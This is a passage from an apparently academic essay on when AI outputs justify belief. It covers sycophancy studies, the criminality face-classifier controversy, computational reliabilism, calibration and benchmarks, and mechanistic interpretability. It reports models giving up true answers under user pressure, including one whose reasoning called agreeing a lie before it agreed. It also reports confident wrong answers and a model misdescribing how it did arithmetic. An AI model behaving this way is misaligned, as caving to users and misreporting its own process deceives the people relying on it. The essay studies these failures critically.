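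γ(P) = the share of claims x, among those the model doesn't reject, for which Pr(P | x) > t

where t is the level of support at which they count the model as believing something. A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also find it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo would then be less stable. Across 12 models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. An answer about where a garden is probably belongs with the cities.

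Dies and colleagues also had a simulated user dispute the models' answers. Among beliefs that the models had supported equally strongly, support for the less stable ones moved more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. Most of the individual differences were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment used models dating from February 2024 to March 2025 and counted movement in either direction, so it doesn't measure how readily current models take back an answer.

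### When a user objects

That question matters because Pritchard uses retraction as evidence of indifference. He says the model usually retracts a false answer as soon as a user points it out. In his view, a confused expert wouldn't give in so readily, and a liar would keep defending the answer.

But someone who cared about the truth would also take back a false answer. To show indifference to the truth, a model would have to give up true answers about as readily as false ones. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested this on six commercial models with arithmetic problems, comparing what happened with and without an objection from the user. When the user stated the opposite answer with some confidence, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. It often redid the calculation, and then usually reached the right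 answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, by about 16 points, and mostly without showing any calculation. Pritchard's description fits Haiku fairly well but not Sonnet.

The same model can behave differently depending on how much it is allowed to write. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open models multiple-choice questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When the model Qwen3-4B had room for only a short reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With room for a full reply, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and abandons a share *k* of its right ones, objecting changes its accuracy by

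(1 − a)c − ak

For Qwen3-4B, which started at 66%, objecting raised accuracy by 5.7 points when the replies were full. But if a model that was right 99% of the time had the same *c* and *k*, objecting would lower its accuracy by 13 points, because nearly all its answers would be right to begin with. An accurate model may well abandon right answers less often, but an overseer should measure this before telling users to ask "Are you sure?"

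A model can correct a sum by reasoning, but reasoning does little to help it locate a garden. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked open models short factual questions and found that a bare objection unsettled right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. The models instead changed their answers when the user suggested another, whether or not it was correct. A tourist who mistakenly insists that Koraku-en is in Tokyo may therefore lead the model to agree.

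Newer commercial models can resist a user's false claim for a while. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Another model played a user who kept insisting on a false claim for up to 25 turns. The tested models endorsed the claim within five turns in 25% to 51% of conversations, and within 25 turns in 65% to 97%. These figures include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model did not give the correct position even at the start.

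DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, correctly said that traffic lights detect the metal in waiting cars, but gave in on the twelfth turn to a user who insisted that the lights weigh the cars. In its written reasoning on that turn, it called agreeing a lie. Tang and colleagues could inspect such reasoning for three of the four models. When Claude gave in, its reasoning still contained the correct fact half the time. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the figure was 83%. If the written reasoning is any guide, these models often had the truth available and said something else, which looks more like insincerity than indifference.

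So Pritchard's description of how models retract answers doesn't hold for 2026 models in general, but these experiments support his view that answers can be fragile, at least for users who argue. They are weaker evidence about users who ask a neutral question once and believe the first answer.

### Checking the answer

Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge by using generative AI. His conclusion applies only to beliefs based solely on the AI's output. A user who knows that models fabricate information and checks their answers can form a safe belief.

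Checking a second, independent source makes a user much less likely to accept a wrong answer. If a chatbot and a guidebook each misplace 1% of gardens, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only 0.01% of gardens, and they will give the same wrong city even less often. Checking a travel site that copied its text from a chatbot, or asking the same chatbot again, adds almost nothing because the errors aren't independent. Being alert isn't enough to catch a mistake, because "Tokyo" would look just as plausible as "Okayama" to someone who has never been to Japan.

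Process certification, which lets users skip such checks, can still fit with Pritchard's view if the certificate gives the user a further basis for her belief. But if she learns from it only that the chatbot is right 99.9% of the time, she is rather like the woman with the lottery ticket, who knows only that the odds favour her belief. It would help her more to learn that the inspector had reworded the questions, repeated them and tried gardens with similar names, and that the chatbot had still named the right city each time.

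## A face classifier with high test scores: when accuracy does not justify belief

An inspector who rewords a question about a garden is looking for ways a chatbot could be right without being dependable. A high score, even on a careful test, is no substitute for that search. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it matched their labels most of the time. *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions* (Wu and Zhang, 2016) reprints the study with a reply to its many critics.

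### The photographs and the scores

Wu and Zhang collected 1,856 photographs of Chinese men aged 18 to 55, none with facial hair or scars. They labelled 730 of the men criminals. Police had published photographs of 330 of them in notices about wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the other 400 photographs in confidence. The remaining 1,126 photographs came from the internet and showed men in jobs ranging from waiter to professor. Wu and Zhang cropped every picture to the face and upper neck, converted it to greyscale and shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels.

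The researchers split the photographs into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. On average, the network classified 89.51% of the photographs correctly. A program that always answered "non-criminal" would have been right about 61% of the time, since 1,126 of the 1,856 photographs had that label.

People often quote a higher figure, 0.954. The philosopher Juan Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, takes it to mean that the network classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but it is an area under a curve (AUC), which measures how well the network ranks photographs:

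AUC = P(a random "criminal" photograph scores higher than a random "non-criminal" one)

Suppose a network gave every criminal a score of 0.3 and everyone else 0.1. Its AUC would be a perfect 1. But if the software labeled a man a criminal only when his score was above 0.5, it would miss every criminal.

As a control, Wu and Zhang gave the same photographs random labels and trained their classifiers again. Average accuracy fell to 48%, about chance. They concluded that only the "intrinsic separability" of the two groups could explain the original result. The control is good evidence that the two sets of photographs differ, but it doesn't show how, because shuffling the labels breaks every link between labels and pictures, including the irrelevant ones. If all the criminals had worn black hats and all the others white hats, a network that had learned only to recognise hats would also have failed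 on random labels.

### What the network may have learned

Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020) give the hats as an example in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*. They point out that every "criminal" picture came from the police and every other picture from the web, so any consistent difference between the sources would have helped the network. Another team later reported 97% accuracy using police mugshots, but all of its mugshots were scans of printed pictures, while the rest of its images were direct photographs of people. To illustrate the danger, Bowyer and colleagues trained a simple classifier that could accurately tell mugshots from pictures in another public collection without using anything distinctive about a person's face.

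Wu and Zhang had anticipated part of this objection. They added random noise to the photographs to drown out traces of particular cameras, and the network still classified 77% of them correctly, so camera traces probably don't explain the whole result. But noise doesn't remove facial expressions. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits, whereas organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had taken most of the others for their websites, and a man posing for his firm's website has some reason to look friendly.

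Critics suggested that the network was just detecting smiles. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiling, and that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles in composite pictures of the non-criminals, though they found those faces somewhat more relaxed. One of the measurements that best separated the groups was the angle between lines drawn from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth. It was wider on average for the non-criminals, and smiling widens it. The study therefore doesn't rule out that the network detected smiles, though this measurement doesn't prove that it did.

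The labels were also doubtful. A wanted man may be innocent, and some of the "non-criminals" may have committed undiscovered crimes. Wu and Zhang later admitted that taking convictions at face value was "a serious oversight", and that they had been unable to control for social class. Even if the network could predict convictions from faces, it might be picking up signs of poverty, or features that make witnesses and judges suspicious.

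No accepted theory connects faces with crime, either. Bowyer and colleagues imagine photographs of one man taken before he ever thinks of committing a crime, while he is planning one, after he has committed it, in prison and after his release. If the label "criminal" fits all of them, his face must have revealed his future from the start. If it fits only the later ones, his face must have changed when he made his plan, carried it out or went to prison. By contrast, faces become lined with age, so there is good reason to expect a network trained to estimate age to work on new faces.

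Even without these problems, a "criminal" verdict about a stranger would usually be wrong. Wu and Zhang calculated this themselves, taking 0.36% of men to be criminals and assuming that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Of 10,000 men, 36 would be criminals. The network would flag about 32 of them and about 697 of the 9,964 others, so only 4.4% of the men it flagged would be criminals. Wu and Zhang cited this result in opposing any practical use of their method.

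### Durán's computational reliabilism

According to process reliabilism, believing such a verdict is unjustified because the process behind it is not reliable for strangers. But an overseer has to discover this before the system has made thousands of mistakes. Durán's theory, computational reliabilism, is partly about where she should look. He holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithmic system generated it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. To make it reliable, people must specify, code, implement and maintain it in line with a range of "reliability indicators".

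Durán understands reliability as a propensity, not just a track record. He follows the philosopher William Alston, for whom a reliable method "would usually deliver favorable results over an appropriate range of cases". Wu and Zhang's test provides a track record for photographs from two kinds of source, but little evidence of how the network would do if the same photographer had taken all the pictures of the criminals and the other men.

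Durán groups the indicators into three types. The first is technical performance, which includes error rates, validation against independent data and tolerance of changed conditions. The second is scientific practice, or how well the system's concepts and measurements fit what experts know about the subject. The third is social assessment, in which scientists, users and the public debate the system and try to replicate its results. The table applies these types to the face classifier and to a language model that advises nurses on doses for children.

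| Type of indicator | The face classifier | A language model for children's doses |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | 89.51% accuracy, but only on photographs from the same sources as the training data | A low error rate on real questions from the ward, and on reworded versions of them |
| Scientific practice | No theory connects the facial measurements with crime | Pharmacists confirm that the answer key follows current guidance and that the questions include everything the dose depends on |
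| Social assessment | Critics found faults, some of which Wu and Zhang conceded | Other hospitals repeat the test, and nurses report errors to someone who can withdraw the model |

Durán argues that the first two types are not enough, even together. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted each patient's risk from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals had been treating them more intensively. Doctors had assumed that the predictions compared patients who received the same care. A hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of their low risk scores would have taken away the care that made those scores accurate.

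The role of the indicators in the theory is less clear. Durán says that Wu and Zhang have no justification for believing that someone is a criminal from his face alone, "regardless of how accurate their algorithm is". Taken literally, this goes beyond reliabilism. If the network would be right about nearly every stranger, a reliabilist should say that believing its verdicts could be justified, much as some reliabilists say about Truetemp. Requiring a background theory would add a further condition. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, describe the indicators as evidence that a process is reliable, which seems a better view. On this view, the lack of a theory matters because it leaves no reason to think that the network detects criminals rather than smiles. A good trial could provide such a reason without a theory.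 Durán himself allows that a drug suggested by pure data analysis could become credible after clinical trials.

### Justification by transparency

The main alternative Durán considers is transparency. On this view, someone is justified in believing an output if she has seen how the algorithm arrived at it and has reason to think the account she was given is correct. For example, a program called LIME can approximate a complicated model with a simpler one for cases close to the one in question. It might show that the model diagnosed flu because the patient was sneezing and had a headache, even though the lack of fatigue counted against that diagnosis.

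Transparency is hard to achieve with large systems because nobody can examine every step of a long computation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone who doesn't know all the elements of it that matter for justification. Durán adds that transparency wouldn't have helped with the face classifier. Even if we could see that the network classified a man as a criminal because of the curve of his lip and the distance between his eyes, we would have no more reason to believe the verdict.

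Durán is right about that, but his argument is weaker where he treats Wu and Zhang's reliance on their AUC as an appeal to transparency. The AUC is calculated from the network's outputs and the correct labels, so it reveals nothing about how the network produces those outputs. He also underrates how much transparency can help us find faults. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) retells a well-known example in which a classifier that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves relied on whether there was snow in the picture. If someone had found that Wu and Zhang's network relied on smiles in the same way, we could have rejected its verdicts without knowing anything about the causes of crime.

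### Rare but grave errors

In a 2020 talk, Humphreys objected that reliabilists pay too much attention to how often an algorithm is right. He argued that a single egregious error can make us stop calling a system reliable, even if it barely changes the system's success rate. He called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors".

Durán's example is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its navigation software had worked on the earlier Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 flew differently. During the flight, a number representing the rocket's horizontal velocity exceeded 32,767, the largest value the software had space to store. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket broke up and destroyed itself.

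Durán agrees that this is a serious challenge, and his answer depends on the source of the error. If the error might be random, he proposes running the algorithm again under similar conditions. If the same grave error recurs, it is probably systematic; if it doesn't, we may attribute it to "epistemic bad luck" and still regard the algorithm as reliable.

Systematic errors call for other responses. When conditions have changed, as when masks made face recognition less accurate, we should stop relying on the system until the old conditions return or someone adapts it. When we have been relying on the wrong indicator, we should replace it once a better one is available. Sometimes nobody thought of the necessary indicator. For example, the NarxCare system wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, for drug misuse because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases, Durán would let scrutiny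 by doctors and others override the remaining indicators.

The reply about random errors doesn't work well for language models, whose answers vary from run to run. If a model recommends ten times the correct dose in 1% of runs, two further runs will both avoid that error 98% of the time (0.99² ≈ 0.98). The overdose would then usually count as a random error under Durán's test, yet the hospital could expect another in about every hundred answers. Durán's other replies are sensible, but in them he concedes much of what Humphreys wanted, since he allows that a single grave error can be a reason to stop relying on a system, at least for a time.

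Humphreys seems to have combined two different worries. One error can be strong evidence about other cases. The Ariane software would have failed again on any flight with such a high horizontal velocity, so it was unreliable in the ordinary sense once those flights counted. An error can also be disastrous without telling us much about the next case. The system may then be as accurate as we thought but too dangerous to use. An overseer can allow for this by estimating the harm that an answer does on average:

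expected harm = Σᵢ pᵢhᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th kind of error and hᵢ is its harm. Suppose one model makes a minor error (harm 1) in 2% of its answers, and another makes a grave error (harm 100) in 0.1%. The second model is wrong a twentieth as often but does five times as much harm per answer on average (0.1 against 0.02).

### Stakes and users

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that the stakes affect what counts as reliable. In a familiar pair of cases they use, you see a long queue at the bank on Friday and decide to come back on Saturday, because you remember that it opens then. If a mistake would cost you only a small fine, people will probably say you know the bank will be open. If a mistake would be disastrous, they may say you don't know until you have checked. Philosophers call the idea that practical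 stakes can affect knowledge "pragmatic encroachment".

Those who reject this view can say that the standard for knowledge stays the same, but that we need better evidence before acting when more depends on being right. An overseer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because either way she should demand a lower error rate from a model that recommends drug doses than from one that recommends restaurants.

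Schmidt and Blatt also object that Durán's earlier definition assigns reliability to the computation alone and leaves out the user. Their example is a robot that draws maps of radiation for the police. The current map is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, so it may miss other contamination in a laboratory. An officer who knows this won't conclude from a map that shows no radiation that the laboratory is safe, but an untrained officer might. Like the nurse who checked doses and her colleague who didn't, the two officers may differ in reliability even though they use the same system. Durán has since acknowledged that the process includes the wider setting, but Schmidt and Blatt say he hasn't worked out what follows from this.

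An overseer therefore has to test users as well as software, and most users, who can't judge a system's reliability themselves, need certifiers to do it. Schmidt and Blatt want developers to give certifiers a "construction model", which lists the system's main design choices and parts, the problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. So computational reliabilism still needs some transparency, even if users never see the construction model.

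Ferrario and colleagues propose measuring the user and the system together. They count it as a further indicator of reliability if the team makes smaller errors than either member would alone:

L(team) < min(L(human), L(AI))

where L is the average error on the same set of cases. The nurse with her weight chart might meet this condition, but the hospital would have to test her without the model to find out. A team can be reliable without meeting it, because nobody can improve on a model that makes no errors. It can also meet the condition and still be unreliable. If a detective and a program are each right 55% of the time and together are right 60% of the time, they have improved on each other but remain poor at the task. Such gains are also hard to achieve. Ferrario and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 studies in which people working with AI on prediction tasks did worse, on average,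 than the better of the two alone.

### Which cases the indicators cover

An indicator is evidence of reliability at a particular task. Wu and Zhang's 89.51% accuracy is good evidence that their network can sort photographs from those sources, but hardly any evidence that it can recognise a criminal. Each of its outputs can be described as an attempt at either task, so the list of indicators doesn't solve the generality problem. Durán's definition refers to "an appropriate range of cases" without saying how to choose it. He admits that he hasn't fully settled which indicators are relevant, how to weigh them or what to do when they conflict.

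The list at least leaves the problem to people better placed to deal with it, such as pharmacists and outside critics. The critics can object if a developer has chosen cases that make the system look better than it is. Judgements from either group won't amount to the general rule Conee and Feldman asked for.

An overseer could also make the mistake of simply counting favourable indicators. Wu and Zhang trained three other kinds of classifier besides their network, and took the "highly consistent results" as evidence that people's faces reveal whether they are criminals. But all four were trained on the same photographs, so a flaw in the photographs could have skewed all the results. It would have been more informative to test the network on photographs that one agency had taken in the same way, before any of the men was a suspect, and see whether it could pick out those whom the courts later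 convicted.

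## Confidence levels on factual questions: what calibration shows

A language model is calibrated at a confidence level of 0.9 if nine out of ten answers it gives with that confidence are right. A user who sees 0.9 beside an answer will naturally assume this is so, but confidence scores can mislead even when they rank answers correctly. For example, a classifier that scores every criminal 0.3 and everyone else 0.1 ranks people perfectly, but its scores would badly mislead anyone who read them as probabilities. *I-CALM* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 14,267 short factual questions. The model could answer and give its confidence as a number from 0 to 1, or say "I don't know" and then give its best guess, again with a number.

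### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. Kalai and colleagues take a strict version of the idea from the statistician Philip Dawid, who applied it to weather forecasters. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and the same should hold for every other percentage.

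To get a single number, researchers usually sort answers into bins by stated confidence and work out the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |cₖ − aₖ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, cₖ is their average stated confidence and aₖ is the share of them that are right. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. ECE depends on how researchers draw the bins, and small bins add noise. With only 20 answers at 90% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model's accuracy would differ from 90% by about five percentage points on average.

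Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, with these invented results:

| Answers | Stated confidence | Number | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All high-confidence answers | 90% | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| – on geography | 90% | 400 | 384 | 96% |
| – on law | 90% | 200 | 156 | 78% |
| All low-confidence answers | 60% | 400 | 240 | 60% |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its 90% confidence is too low for geography and too high for law. It makes 24 fewer errors than that confidence implies in geography and 24 more in law, so the differences cancel out. A law firm that relied on the 90% figure would expect 20 errors in the 200 law answers and get 44.

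Calibration is also different from accuracy. This model is right 78% of the time. A second model that got the same questions right and said "78%" every time would also be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which answers to check. A reviewer who checks the first model's 400 low-confidence answers will find 160 of its 220 errors. If she checks 400 of the second model's answers, she has to pick them at random and will find about 88 errors.

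The second model lacks discrimination, which means its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUC that Wu and Zhang used for faces can also measure this. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The first model's AUC is 0.71, and the second's is 0.5, no better than chance.

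The Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. It is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. The first model scores 0.150 and the second 0.172.

### What the early experiments found

Much of the research on this subject goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It tested Anthropic models, most of them only pretrained, with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters were well calibrated. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models were biased against choosing it.

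They also had a model answer questions and then asked it whether each answer was true or false. Without examples, the model's probability for "true" mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated. Showing the model several of its other attempts before it judged an answer also helped, at least on questions with short answers.

In a third experiment, the researchers trained models to predict whether they would get a question right before answering it. They collected 30 answers to each trivia question, so that if 20 were right, the model learned to predict about two thirds. After training on trivia alone, the largest model's predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions but often poorly calibrated on other tasks. On a story-completion task, its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always saying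 50%. On arithmetic, it was better than on trivia at distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't (AUC 0.93 against 0.86), yet its Brier score was worse (0.194 against 0.151). So a model can discriminate well on a new subject even when its calibration there is poor. Once the training included arithmetic and two other tasks, the Brier score for arithmetic fell to 0.042.

### How training changes confidence

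Kalai and colleagues explain why a model tends to be calibrated after pretraining. Pretraining penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. If the model gave too much probability to a class of likely-looking texts, scaling those probabilities down would reduce the penalty, so training tends to remove the error. They reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

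Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to increase the reward it receives. For mathematics and code, developers often base the reward only on whether the answer is correct, so overconfidence doesn't reduce it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, became more accurate when trained this way, but its overconfidence on a set of competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on the paper's measure.

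Miscalibration is sometimes easy to correct. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but that applying one formula to make all their probabilities less extreme largely fixed this on three different tests. Such a correction can't improve discrimination, because if a model gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence, no formula applied to that number will separate them.

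Tests can also discourage honest confidence. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a passable answer containing invented facts. They propose that each question should state a confidence target t, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

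p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a target of 90% the penalty is nine points, and for 75% it is three (the paper has two, which must be a slip). A tester can then vary the target and see whether the model abstains when it should, without asking it for a number at all.

Developers can build the same incentive into training. *RL-ARC* (2026) describes a reward that combines correctness with the Brier score. The simplest reward of this kind is y − (c − y)². If the model's answer has a chance q of being right, its average reward is

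q² − (c − q)²

The second term is zero when the model states its true chance of being right, so the model scores best by reporting that chance accurately. The first term grows with q, so the model can't raise its score by deliberately choosing wrong answers and giving them low confidence.

Such training can work well. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), most of a model's errors were confident before the training and low-confidence after it, with no loss of accuracy. But the improvement may not carry over to harder questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, after reinforcement learning that rewarded calibration, accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower. One obstacle, according to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*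 (2026), is that these models write their confidence as text and in practice use only a few different numbers.

### How well current models do

Calibration varies a lot among recent models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compares AI agents on questions whose evidence is either clean or buried. In the clean condition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a confidence of 90% or more. Its average confidence in these answers was 98.5%, which implies about two errors, but 21 were wrong. Nearly all its answers fell in this range, so its confidence did little to help identify the wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

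On research mathematics, a version of the same OpenAI model was better at ranking problems by its chance of solving them than at estimating that chance. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had it choose 100 open conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle. Letting the model choose the problems doesn't explain its overconfidence, because a calibrated model would still settle about 70% of the conjectures to which it gave a 70% chance.

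ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 somewhat older models 200 multiple-choice questions, some of them close to unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and always saying 25%. The paper stresses that the most accurate model, Gemini, was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence, since the top two models tied and a Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a clearer case. Gemini 3 was the second-best model there but had an ECE of 0.27, while Claude Opus 4.5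 was much better calibrated and only 41% accurate.

A model that abstains is also expressing its confidence, if crudely. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual recall that subtracts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for an abstention. The best score at the time was 4.8 out of 100, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page, and only three models scored above zero. At the start of November 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* was 54, even though the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. The published scores imply roughly the following results for two of the leading models:

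| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% | 54 |

(Rounding makes the second row add up to 101%.)

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list. But of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to about 69%, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate, which is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are invented.

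Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty for wrong answers, Fable beats Carbon by 68 to 59. With Kalai and colleagues' nine-point penalty, Fable's score would drop to about −130 and Carbon's would stay above zero. That comparison is a little unfair to Fable, which might have abstained more if the instructions had mentioned such a penalty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, shows how a developer can change the balance between answering and abstaining. Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is about the same.

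### Calibrated on which questions?

A process reliabilist can use stated confidence to help define the process type. "Answers this model gives at 90% confidence" is a narrower type than "answers this model gives", and calibration measures how reliable it is. But "answers about law that this model gives at 90% confidence" is narrower still, and in the invented example its reliability is 78%. If that is the type that counts for a lawyer, he can't use the model's overall calibration to judge how reliable its answers are.

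A model can't be expected to be calibrated within every possible type. The narrowest types contain a single answer, and to be calibrated on all of them a model would need 100% confidence in every correct answer and 0% in every wrong one. The reliabilist therefore has to choose the type first, as the hospital did with children's doses, and an evaluator needs enough answers of that type to test calibration. The 200 law answers are enough to show that 90% is the wrong confidence level for law, but 20 would be too few.

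A calibrated model may still be unreliable. If it assigns 50% confidence to its answers and half of them are right, a user isn't justified in simply believing them, though she might be justified in being 50% confident of each.

### Knowing when to answer

The virtue epistemologist Sosa holds that reflective knowledge requires the competence to judge when one's abilities are good enough for the task. His example is a hunter, who has to judge which shots are worth taking as well as shoot straight. The model with its constant 78% lacks this second-order competence. A model that had it would answer when its ability was good enough for the question and abstain when it wasn't, so it would need discrimination as well as calibration.

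A model's confidence might discriminate between its right and wrong answers only because the model has learned which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues partly tested for this with two models of similar ability trained on different texts. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests a little self-knowledge in addition to a general sense of difficulty.

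Someone knows "full well", in Sosa's phrase, only if their second-order judgement also guides their first-order judgement. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that the stated confidence of four models was poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.16 and 0.27. Their stated confidence still helped predict when they would abstain, beyond what the probabilities they gave their answers could predict. We would expect this if the models had some judgement of their own ability and acted on it, but stated it in poorly calibrated numbers.

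The opposite failure, in which a model confidently gives an answer it is unsure of, is more worrying. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" of this in Claude Opus 5. The model's uncertainty would be useful to the user, but the answer doesn't convey it.

An overseer can be less strict than Sosa about whether the competence belongs to the model itself. She can accept a separate program that corrects the model's stated confidence, as long as the program stays in place and somebody readjusts it when the model changes.

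### Is 99% confidence a lottery ticket?

A defender of the safety condition on knowledge can accept all of this and still deny that the user gains knowledge. Suppose a model gives an answer with 99% confidence, and its answers at that confidence level are right 99% of the time on this subject. A user who believes the answer for that reason alone is in much the same position as Pritchard's woman with the lottery ticket, who has excellent odds of being right that she has lost but still doesn't know it. Better calibration would only give the user a more exact estimate of the odds.

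The lottery comparison doesn't quite fit a model whose confidence discriminates well between right and wrong answers. The odds on a lottery ticket are the same whether it is going to win or lose, but a model's confidence changes from answer to answer and might well have been lower if the answer had been wrong. In the invented example, 160 of the 220 wrong answers had the lower confidence figure. The defender of safety can reply that the other 60 had the same 90% confidence as the 540 right answers.

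For many decisions, the overseer can accept the philosopher's point that the user may not know an answer is right. To weigh the harm that errors would do, the overseer needs to know how likely they are, and she can estimate this from a calibrated model's confidence levels. When the model's confidence is very high, the user can also know that the answer is very probably right and act accordingly.

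The difference matters in practice when someone records an answer without its confidence figure. People usually write down what they know, pass it on and combine it with other things they know without keeping track of the odds. Suppose a clerk copies 30 answers into a patient's file as plain facts, and each is 99% likely to be right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 30 are right is about 74% (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74). The overseer can require the clerk to include the confidence figures, or have someone check each answer before it goes in without one.

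She also has a reason to ask what causes the remaining 1% of errors. Imagine two models that state 99% confidence in every answer and are right about 99% of medical questions. One makes a random error in 1% of its runs, whatever the question. The other always gives the same answer to the same question, so it is always wrong about the same 1% of questions. A defender of safety should prefer the second model because many of its right answers are stable, whereas the first could easily have got any of its right answers wrong.

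Yet the first model is much easier to improve. If the hospital asks it each question three times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 0.03%, provided the slips are independent. Asking the second model three times doesn't help, and if all its wrong answers concern one drug, every patient who takes that drug is at risk. So safety by itself is a poor guide to which model the overseer should choose, but the pattern of errors matters a great deal. Calibration doesn't reveal that pattern, because the two models state the same confidence and are right equally often. Repeating the questions would tell the models apart, though it wouldn't explain why the second model makes the errors it does.

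## How a model adds 36 and 59: what evidence from inside the model shows

To explain a model's errors or successes, researchers can examine the computation that produced them by reading or altering the model's internal states. Evidence obtained this way is called mechanistic evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The model answers 95 and, when asked how, says it carried the 1, but it actually uses a different method.

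### Two pathways to 95

A network processes text in layers, and most layers contain thousands of simple units called neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to approximate what the model's neurons do, using 30 million "features", of which about 235 are active at a time on average. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 9. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature active for a particular question affected later features and the answer, and drew the strongest connections as a graph.

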